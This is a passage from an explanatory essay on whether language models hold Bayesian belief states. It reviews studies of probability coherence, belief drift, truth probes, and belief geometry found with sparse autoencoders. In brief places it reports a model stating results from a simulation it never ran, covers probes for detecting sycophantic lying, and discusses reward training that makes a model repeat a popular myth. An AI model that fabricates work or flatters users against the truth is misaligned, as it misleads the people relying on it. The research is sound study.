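| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
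| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap in log-odds, but GLM's is mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Much of Gemini's would persist. This persistent gap is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For Claude Opus, the estimate is zero, but the 95% interval extends to 0.14, so some inconsistency is possible. The persistent gaps mostly differ in size and direction from item to item, so a fixed correction would not work.

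The gaps almost disappear on the simpler items that state every number. They are largest on claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. (The last column of the table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.) This is partly unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one is wrong. But you can't tell from the gap alone which answer is closer to the truth. When the gap was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

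A small gap does not guarantee accuracy either. A model that answered 50% to every question about the textile plant would have a gap of zero, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. GPT's direct answers were off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times its average gap, though some of that error comes from turning words like "usually" into numbers.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) applies the same approach to Bayes' rule, comparing the posteriors that two language models and a group of people reported with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Both models' posteriors were consistently too low, but their errors clustered much closer to zero than people's did.

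### Drift without evidence

A second test is whether the stated probabilities change over time as a Bayesian observer's beliefs would. The observer's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

In the earlier example of coins A and B, which land heads 80% and 40% of the time, the observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for coin A. The next flip has a 60% chance of being heads, which would raise that probability to 2/3, and a 40% chance of being tails, which would lower it to 1/4. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, the same as the starting probability. If the observer could expect the flip to raise this probability on average, they should have raised it already. For the same reason, a belief should not drift when a model's only new input is its own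 output, which contains no new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models' predictions often fail to behave like a posterior. In their example, a drug trial has 100 patients, and half of the results are in. A company asks a language model to simulate the other 50 patients one at a time, adding each result to the prompt. The simulated results provide no new information about the drug, so the model's forecast for patient 100 should on average equal its forecast for patient 51. Falck and colleagues call a failure of this kind an "introspective hallucination".

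Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve and simple patient records. After seeing 50 coin flips, most of the models passed the test on the next 25 simulated flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 simulated flips. In the main bell-curve test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that these models do not learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way.

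I think this conclusion is too broad. A language model's token probabilities together assign a probability to every possible text, and those probabilities automatically obey the law of total probability. The forecast drifted from one position in the list to the next, which is a mistake only if the order of the data doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter in a drug trial, so the company has good reason to distrust the simulation. But, as with Llama's lists of numbers, a Bayesian who expected changes could behave the same way. The result is strong evidence against a Bayesian model that treats order as irrelevant, but weaker evidence against belief states in general.

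*From Drift to Coherence*, from June 2026, moves the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The experimenters had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly while its earlier answers stayed in the prompt, and read the exact probability of each option from the model's output. These probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt began with five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones also reduced the drift sharply.

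The paper treats the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but the probabilities would also settle if the model merely tended to repeat what was in its context. On one set of common-sense questions, the model chose the right option 78% of the time when asked once, 50% when the experimenters averaged over a long run of repeated answers, and 78% when that run started with five independent answers. The effect on calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, was also mixed. On the same questions, the calibration error was 0.11 with one answer, 0.20 with repeated answers that started with five independent ones, and 0.07 when fine-tuning was added. The paper acknowledges that Bayesian inference requires the martingale property, but that this property does not guarantee good calibration.

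Drift can also occur while a model reasons. In *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote out their reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated how confident the text was at each stage. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and topic, a higher starting belief predicted a more positive change in belief. On the opinion questions, when the starting belief was ten percentage points higher, the change at each step was about one point more positive. Random errors in rating the starting belief would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so they are unlikely to explain the result. On the forecasting questions, the combinations with more drift also had less accurate forecasts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not examine in depth models trained with reinforcement learning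 to reason at length.

### Dutch books and exact posteriors

Filbry and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities permit a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. If it paid 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a Democrat wins and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if someone else wins, it would spend $1.05 and get back $1.

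The tests covered three rules. An event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to one, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, each of three models broke most of these rules in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios.

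Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models lack a representation that persists across conversations. But the researchers counted any violation, however small, and the models' answers were partly random, so some of the failures may be the kind of noise that Potash removed. The success within one conversation is easy to explain, since a model that can see its first answer only has to subtract it from 100% to get the second.

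Two further tasks test how models update on evidence. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compute the reference posterior by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgments about each answer. In ProteinWorld, the model receives a full set of probabilities for invented proteins and measurements, so the researchers can calculate the correct posterior without relying on the model's judgments.

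Without reasoning, all five models tested soon diverged from the reference posterior on both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was on average over 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian who chose its own questions or measurements. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to exact posteriors on the simpler version of ProteinWorld. On 20 Questions, the best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

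In one ProteinWorld case, a single measurement ruled out two of four proteins. Gemma gave the remaining two probabilities of 64% and 36% without reasoning, and the correct 97% and 3% with reasoning.

A harder version of the task has no exact formula for the posterior, so the model needs to run a simulation. In one case, Gemini correctly inferred this but had no way to run code, and it reported results from a simulation it never ran. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct posterior was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a program that drew a million random samples and gave that protein 27%. Across the harder task, Gemini with code performed about as well as the ideal Bayesian.

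### From stated probabilities to internal ones

Incoherent answers can come from a coherent internal state. A model trained on text predicts what someone would write, which may differ from the model's own best estimate. Suppose the model gives a two-thirds chance that the writer would put an event at 30%, and a one-third chance that the writer would say 50%. Both possible writers are coherent, so they would put the opposite event at 70% and 50%. If the model is asked about the event and its opposite in separate conversations, it may give one writer's answer to the first question and the other's to the second. The two numbers then sum to 80% or 120%. This would happen four times in nine even if the model's uncertainty about the writer were exactly right.

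Averaging many answers would remove that inconsistency, but it wouldn't remove people's errors about probability, which a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce.

A model can also answer a different question from the one asked, even when it can supply the numbers it needs. In one of Potash's items, the model gets records of batteries from two production lines and must estimate what share would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly. In separate conversations, DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly gave each line's share of the batteries and the proportion of that line's batteries that keep their capacity when charged slowly. Together these imply 60.5%. When Potash asked for the overall share directly, the model answered 67.35%, which is the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the better line.

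Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a common cause behind a model's different answers about the same case. They asked models for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets, to each case from medicine, the game Werewolf and social science. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the strongest models, and for the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

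Weaker models were less predictable. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet, even if the payoffs were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities. However, the inferred number is a statistical summary of the answers, and nobody has located it in the activations.

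The flight-recommendation experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues did compare answers with activations. After the model was trained on users' choices, its activations contained better information than its answers showed. Before either kind of extra training, the same model answered at close to chance, and linear probes found no sign of the relevant beliefs. A model that answers poorly may therefore have a useful internal belief or no detectable one, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

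Coherent answers are just as ambiguous, because a model can calculate them as it writes. In the ProteinWorld case with four proteins, Gemma applied the bell-curve formula to each protein in its reasoning, then rescaled the results to sum to one. In the harder case, Gemini used a program to do the calculation. A network that does this has to set up the problem correctly, but it need not have held the posterior in its activations beforehand. The same applies to Potash's results, since all seven models could reason before answering. However, more reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900.

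The reasoning a model writes can also change the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in those probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written. Some of what looks like a stable belief may therefore form only as the model writes its reasoning.

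The tests without reasoning are the most relevant to the conjecture about activations, and their results are mostly poor. But they also require models to do a lot of arithmetic without writing out the steps. On ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most probable protein even without reasoning, but gave it the wrong probability. They may have held only a rough belief, or they may have held an accurate one and been unable to convert it into a number.

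## Would Bayesian internals tell us where to look for a model's beliefs?

Bayesian internals would narrow the search. If the conjecture holds for language models, researchers would know roughly what shape a belief takes in the activations, how many dimensions it needs and how it should move when new evidence arrives. They currently build probes for truth without this guidance. However, they couldn't tell from the theory which part of the shape stands for which fact, so they would still have to work out what each belief is about.

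### How truth probes work

Most searches for a model's beliefs look for a general marker of truth. Researchers give the model a list of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the residual stream at the last token of each, and train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, do this separately at every layer. They subtract the average activation from each recorded vector and fit the formula

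p = σ(w · h)

h is the resulting vector, w is a list of weights that training adjusts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with truth in the training statements. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth well, but the training statements contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested the probes on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

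In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that sum to one, as they should if the direction represents truth. But many other properties pass this test. If most Westerners believe a statement, most don't believe its negation, so the direction could represent popular opinion instead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give this example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency is enough to identify a belief.

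### How well truth probes generalise now

Later work explains some of these failures. Poulis and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on simple statements about cities almost perfectly separated true from false in new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

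A direction that tracked only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia don't belong together. In the middle layers, the same training yields a direction that works for both kinds of statement.

The best layer to probe depends on the type of statement. Truth directions for simple facts appear in early layers, while those for arithmetic and counting appear much later. Probes also transfer poorly to statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, and a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations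 therefore contained information about the answer that the first probe missed.

Even the wording of the prompt can change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model gives one answer when asked neutrally and switches to the user's answer when the user claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so there is a general direction that training on one kind of truth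 doesn't find.

The angle between two probes' directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. When Ying and colleagues gave less weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, the figure rose to 98%. Emneby and colleagues had the same problem with Mess3. The weighted measure requires a probe already trained on the new kind of data, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one in a domain without labels.

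### What a belief state would add

First, the conjecture would give researchers a more informative target for training probes. A truth probe's output p looks like a degree of belief, but truth probes are trained on settled facts, so their training includes no examples labeled 70%. A belief-state probe is trained on the correct posterior for each context. In the example of the two biased coins, it would learn to output two-thirds after one head and 80% after two. Fewer accidental correlates of truth could match a whole range of values.

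The theory also predicts the shape of the belief states and their number of dimensions. Probabilities for d hidden states sum to one, so they have d − 1 degrees of freedom. Two states give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Ordinary truth probes have far more freedom. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, each had 4,096 weights and was trained on at most 1,400 statements. With more weights than statements, some direction will separate almost any labelling of the training set. Testing on new statements would expose a direction that fits by luck, but not one that represents something merely correlated with truth. If a researcher already knew which plane contained a triangle of beliefs, three well-placed labelled examples would be enough to determine the scale.

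This prediction casts doubt on the search for a single truth direction. Suppose a model reading a detective story holds a belief about whether the cook, the gardener or the butler did it. The probability of "the cook did it" is one coordinate of the triangle, and the probability of "the cook or the gardener did it" is the sum of two. A linear probe can easily read both, but their directions differ, and a fact from another story would have yet another direction. A truth probe instead looks for a common marker on whatever sentence the model has just read. A predictor might well have such a marker, since a writer who has made one false statement is more likely to make another. But the marker would represent a belief about the text, and a model could hold beliefs about the murder without it.

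The conjecture also gives a reason to read several layers together. For the RRXOR process, researchers found the full belief only when they combined all the layers. Truth probes also picked up facts and arithmetic at different depths.

The most useful addition may be to test whether a probe's reading changes by the right amount as evidence accumulates. Suppose a story gives even odds that a bridge is closed, and each of several independent witnesses is right 80% of the time. After one witness says it is closed, the probability should be 80%. If a second agrees, it should rise to 94%, and if a third then disagrees, it should return to 80%. But if the second witness merely repeated the first, the probability should stay at 80% after the second report and fall to 50% after the third. A probe that had learned to count mentions of a closed bridge, or to detect a confident tone, would get this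 last case wrong. Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues tested their probes on other kinds of statement, but did not test this kind of updating.

### Separate subspaces for separate facts

If a model had to give a probability to every combination of facts in a text, its belief would be impossibly large. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks avoid this by keeping separate beliefs about independent parts of the world, each in its own subspace of the residual stream.

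The smallest case has two unrelated facts, each true or false. Suppose the first has a probability of 70% and the second 60%. A joint belief covers four combinations:

- both true: 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%
- only the first true: 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%
- only the second true: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%
- neither true: 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%

These four numbers sum to one, so storing them takes three dimensions. But 70% and 60% are enough to calculate all four, and storing those takes only two. In general, for parts with d₁, d₂, … hidden states, the joint belief needs d₁ × d₂ × … − 1 dimensions, while the factored belief needs (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. For ten true-or-false facts, the joint belief needs 1,023 dimensions and the factored belief needs 10.

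The factored belief loses nothing only if the facts stay independent given everything the model has read. Suppose a security camera shows a painting on a wall. There is a 90% chance that the painting is there and the camera is untampered, and a 10% chance that thieves took the painting and tampered with the camera to hide it. "The painting is gone" and "the camera was tampered with" then each have a probability of 10%. Treating them as independent would put the chance of both at 1% instead of 10%. It would also give a 9% chance to the painting being gone while an untampered camera shows it on the wall, which is impossible. To avoid these errors, the model needs to represent the two facts in a shared subspace.

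To test whether networks learn a joint belief or a factored one, the researchers ran five processes at once, three versions of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. They combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not show which outputs they combined. A joint belief would need 242 dimensions and a factored one 10. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135 to reach that level. The result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions available, so lack of space does not explain it. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to perpendicular.

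In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are random, its beliefs about the five processes become dependent on each other, and factoring them loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the factored form. A model might therefore store two facts as if they were independent when they aren't, especially if the connection between them rarely affects its predictions. A probe could then read each fact's probability correctly and still give the wrong probability that both are true.

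Factoring would make beliefs easier to look for, because researchers could study one small subspace at a time. But the evidence comes from synthetic data, and in these processes each part's belief corresponds exactly to a forecast of that part's next output, as with Mess3. So the experiment shows that networks separate the parts, but not that they store more about each part than that forecast.

### A search inside Gemma

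In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such subspaces in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, without deciding in advance what the beliefs should be about. He started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. His dictionary had 16,384 directions, which researchers call features, and many of them respond to a recognisable kind of text.

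The search had three steps:

1. Group features whose directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.
2. Feed the model ordinary web text and check whether each group's contribution to the activations fills a triangle or its equivalent with more corners.
3. Keep the groups with the best fit.

On a small transformer trained on five combined processes like those above, the method found a separate group for each process, with fits ranging from an R² of 0.31 to 0.89. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates, 11 of them triangles and two with four corners. For comparison, Levinson also assembled "null clusters" from random features, and only three passed the geometric screening.

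A triangle by itself doesn't show that the model holds a belief. Suppose three features respond separately to first-, second- and third-person text. Plotted together, they form the corners of a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture, such as a 60% chance of first person and a 40% chance of second. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, because the features cover different regions of the space like tiles.

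To rule it out, he compared two ways of predicting the model's output. For each of 50 tokens, he tried to predict the probability the model gave it, first from the position in the triangle and then from the best single feature in the group. If the position is only a by-product of tiling, he reasons, the best single feature should do just as well. He ran the test near the corners and again in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version:

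| Group | Suggested meaning of the corners | Tokens where position won, near corners | Tokens where position won, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 | Simple, formal or complex syntax | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | Simple, formal third-person or instructional text | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
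| 512_504 | Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| 768_596 | Third, first or second person | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three null clusters | – | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

A caption in the paper mentions a null cluster that passes the interior test, but this appears to be a mistake. In the results, position won for none of the 50 tokens in any of the three null clusters, and the paper's text and conclusion both report that all three failed.

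Five real candidates passed and no null clusters did, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only three null clusters. If chance alone decided which five of the 16 groups passed, all three null clusters would fail 29% of the time. Two of the three were also about twice the size of the largest real candidate, so they are not a close match for the candidates.

The test doesn't fully rule out tiling either. Suppose three features each respond to one kind of text, with no mixtures, and a token's log-probability averages −3, −2 and −1 in the three kinds. If the kinds are equally common, the position in the triangle accounts for all the variation between them. The best single feature accounts for only three-quarters, because it can only separate one kind from the other two. The position therefore does better on the test even though every point sits at a corner. For a triangle,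 comparing the position with the best pair of features would be fairer.

Levinson also tried to steer the model towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the new text matched that corner's description. The steering score is the share of successes under the best settings. Of the eight real candidates he tested, only 768_596 scored higher than the best null cluster. He describes it as the only group where prediction and steering both support a belief, but no other group could have met both conditions, because the other four that passed the predictive test had corners too hard to recognise for steering to be scored. 768_596 also failed the interior test, and the judge could rarely recognise its second-person corner even in unsteered text.

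All 13 candidates seem to concern grammar or style. This makes sense for a text predictor, since grammatical person affects almost every sentence, but it weakens the hope that the largest and clearest structures will be beliefs about the world.

### Four criteria for a belief

If a search finds a promising structure, researchers need a way to decide whether it counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

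*Accuracy* means the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means they satisfy the laws of probability, stay the same when someone rephrases the statement, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". *Uniformity* means one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. *Use* means the model relies on the representation to produce its output, which researchers can check by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes as it should.

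In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four to linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially good for individual heads, so these may be better places to look than the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads.

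Finding one direction that meets every criterion may be harder. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along several truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. The general direction, which had done best on uniformity, weakened it and so did poorly on use. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic answers. Still, the model may not rely on a direction that is good for monitoring it.

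A belief state would make some of these criteria easier to meet. If a model stores a proper probability distribution over hidden states, the probability of an event can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of the states in which it holds, and the results are automatically coherent. Uniformity would need a different interpretation, because a factored model has no single direction for all facts. Herrmann and Levinstein count a more elaborate method as uniform if a theory specifies where to look for each belief, and the conjecture could help provide such a theory.

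In 2024 they deliberately left out any rule for how beliefs should change over time, because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires one and the methods for testing it seemed too immature. But updating is central to the conjecture. A representation could meet all four criteria and still not be posterior-like because it responds to new evidence in the wrong way.

### One geometry, many meanings

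Many different hidden models generate the same data, which is the main limit on all this. In the notation used earlier, a process assigns a text the probability ηT(x₁)T(x₂)…1, where η is the starting belief, each T(x) is the table for one token, and 1 is a column of ones. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace η with ηM, each T(x) with M⁻¹T(x)M, and the final column with M⁻¹1. Each M cancels with the M⁻¹ next to it, so every text keeps the same probability, but each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. A network could use either version and predict equally well.

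Requiring the coordinates to be ordinary probabilities rules out many but not all of these alternatives. For example, the Zero-One-Random process had both a three-state and a four-state description that used ordinary probabilities. Even when the shape has clear corners, it doesn't show what each corner represents.

In the security camera example, if thieves always tamper with the camera and nobody else ever does, the model needs only one number for its belief, here 10%. That number could mean "the camera was tampered with", "the painting is gone" or "there are thieves in the building". The line segment looks the same in each case and responds to evidence in the same way. A researcher can distinguish these meanings only if the training data includes cases where one is true and the others are false, such as when a technician covers the lens during repairs. Using more than one coordinate would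 then help the model predict, and the researcher can find the one for tampering by checking which coordinate moves when the technician covers the lens.

But researchers can label only the cases in which they know what happened. Suppose one coordinate represents whether the camera was tampered with, and another represents whether a careful guard would conclude that it was. The two agree whenever the guard judges correctly, and they update in the same way on any evidence the guard can understand. They differ when the tampering is too subtle for the guard to notice, which is when people would most want to consult the model. Knowing the geometry would narrow the candidates, but choosing among them would still depend on labels that people can supply. If the model also describes the scene with variables unlike our own, a problem known as ontology mismatch, it may have no coordinate for tampering.

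## Would Bayesian internals separate what a model believes from what it says?

Bayesian internals would separate belief from output in some cases. If a model's activations encode the right answer and later training changed only what the model writes, a probe could find the mismatch. But a text predictor's posterior is mainly about what produced the text, and it covers the facts only where they help predict someone's words. Later training may also change the belief itself, and then the model's false answers would match what it believes.

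### A belief about the writer

Suppose a predictor reads health pages that discuss a certain myth. Careful sources write 90% of these pages and repeat the myth 5% of the time. Careless sources write the other 10% and repeat it 90% of the time. Before reading anything, the predictor should expect a page to repeat the myth with a probability of

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 13.5%

Now the page opens in capital letters with an advertisement for a miracle cure, which is 20 times likelier from a careless source. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a careful source and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for a careless one, or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling. The chance of the myth becomes

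0.31 × 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.9 = 64%

The opening contains no evidence about whether the myth is true. If the predictor also represents whether the myth is true, the probability it assigns to the myth should not change. Someone who saw only the forecasts might think that the model's beliefs about medicine had changed or that it had started to lie, when it had only revised its guess about the writer.

Such guesses are often useful for predicting real text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and points out that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

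Ray, Riechers and Shai worked out what a belief about sources should look like in the activations when each source has hidden states. The probability of a state is the weight on its source multiplied by the probability of the state given that source. If source A has a weight of 0.31 and a 0.5 probability of being in its first state, that state's overall probability is 0.155. For a source with three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle that shrinks as the source's weight falls.

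To test this, they trained a four-layer transformer on sequences that each came from one of two versions of Mess3. Both versions used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed which version had produced a sequence. On new sequences, a linear map recovered the correct belief over all six states with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The belief has five dimensions and the next-token forecast only two, so the network had kept much more information than its forecast contained.

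If language models store beliefs this way, some of those beliefs could be hard to read. When a source's weight drops to 1%, the differences between its states shrink to 1% of their full size, and noise could hide them. Similarly, a fact that a model uses only to predict careful writers might become hard to detect once the context suggests a careless writer. But Ray and colleagues note that a network could avoid this shrinking by storing the weights separately from the beliefs within each source. Their experiment covers small networks and two sources.

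### When prediction requires the truth

In the myth example, the predictor only needed to represent how often each kind of source repeats the myth, not that the myth is false.

A fact helps to predict text only if somebody's words depend on it. A bridge closure affects news reports, bus timetables and what drivers say, so inferring whether the bridge is closed improves many predictions at once. Nobody's words depend on whether a beach has an even number of grains of sand, so pretraining gives a model no reason to hold a belief about it. A myth that every writer accepts is an intermediate case. A model can predict their statements about it from their beliefs alone, and the truth helps only where it affects something they record, such as patients failing to recover after a supposed cure.

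Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a specific reason for predictors to represent truth: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They built a small artificial language in which every sequence makes two claims, like "The capital of France is Paris" followed by "Churchill's nationality is British". In a share ρ of the sequences both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. A predictor that knows which kind of sequence it is reading can save up to

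H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of loss on the second answer. This is one bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A network learned a linear encoding of truth even when 99% of its training data was true, which left only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a given sequence was true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. At around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident of the correct second answer when the first was false. When all the training data was true, no linear truth encoding appeared.

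Llama-3-8B has the same sensitivity. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted its activations towards the average for true statements, that probability tended to rise again, so the model's output depends on this direction.

The artificial network, however, learned to represent whether a passage was reliable, which is another belief about the source. "True" also meant the most common answer in the training data. If most texts repeat a myth, a truth direction learned this way would mark the myth as true.

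It is also unclear how strongly falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues used labels for events in news articles and found that two events marked as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels concern whether the event happened, so a newspaper that correctly reports that a strike did not take place can have an event marked as false in an accurate article.

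### Characters, roles and reality

To predict stories and reported speech, a model must track what people believe as well as what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models do this by giving them texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then had to complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual color.

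Copying the contents of one small subspace of the activations from one prompt into another changed which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. It changed the answer about the real cup almost as well, with 87% to 95% of the effect in three models. The subspace holds a colour but does not determine whether that is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the cup's real colour.

Two other subspaces, at the end of the question, make that choice. One selects the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and the other selects its real colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the subspace for Anna's belief reduced accuracy on questions about her from 96% to zero. Removing the one for reality reduced accuracy on questions about the cup from 100% to 2%.

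A researcher who found only the stored colour could therefore mistake a character's belief for a fact. In one model, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna or the clause about reality, so that part of the network did encode the distinction. But the subspace that controlled the answer did not depend on that distinction.

The experiments used short templates, a few colours and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. "Reality" in these templates is only what the narrator asserts, so answering "red" shows that a model has understood the text but doesn't show that it believes anything is red. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states count as beliefs.

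The distinction is harder to draw when the character is the assistant. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 to separate right from wrong answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Their first probe reversed its readings when the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then trained a more robust probe by including opposite-day examples.

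Next they gave the model conversations in which an AI discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The sturdier probe still classified general science questions correctly. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", its readings reversed. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

In the myth example, the model's belief about the facts stayed fixed while its belief about the writer changed. Here the probe's reading changed along with the answer. The probe may have picked up what is true according to the conversation, which is a belief about the text. Or the conversation may have changed the model's belief about the world, as it could for a reader who trusted the speaker. In both cases, the probe's reading would match the answer even though the answer had become false.

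### What training by reward can change

In terms of the conjecture, the probability that a model gives an answer a can be written as

P(a) = Σ P(s) P(w) P(a | s, w)

where the sum runs over every source s and every way the world might be, w. (This assumes that, given the context, the source and the facts are independent.) Reward training can make an answer more likely by changing how sources report what they know, P(a | s, w), the weights on the sources, P(s), or the belief about the world, P(w).

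Suppose users enjoy hearing the health myth, and reward training raises the model's chance of repeating it from 13.5% to 64%. Assume that the model was almost certain the myth was false, that a careful source repeats a claim 5% of the time if it is false and 95% if it is true, and that a careless source repeats it 90% of the time regardless. Any of these changes would be enough:

| What training changes | How much it changes | Chance of repeating the myth | Model's probability that the myth is true |
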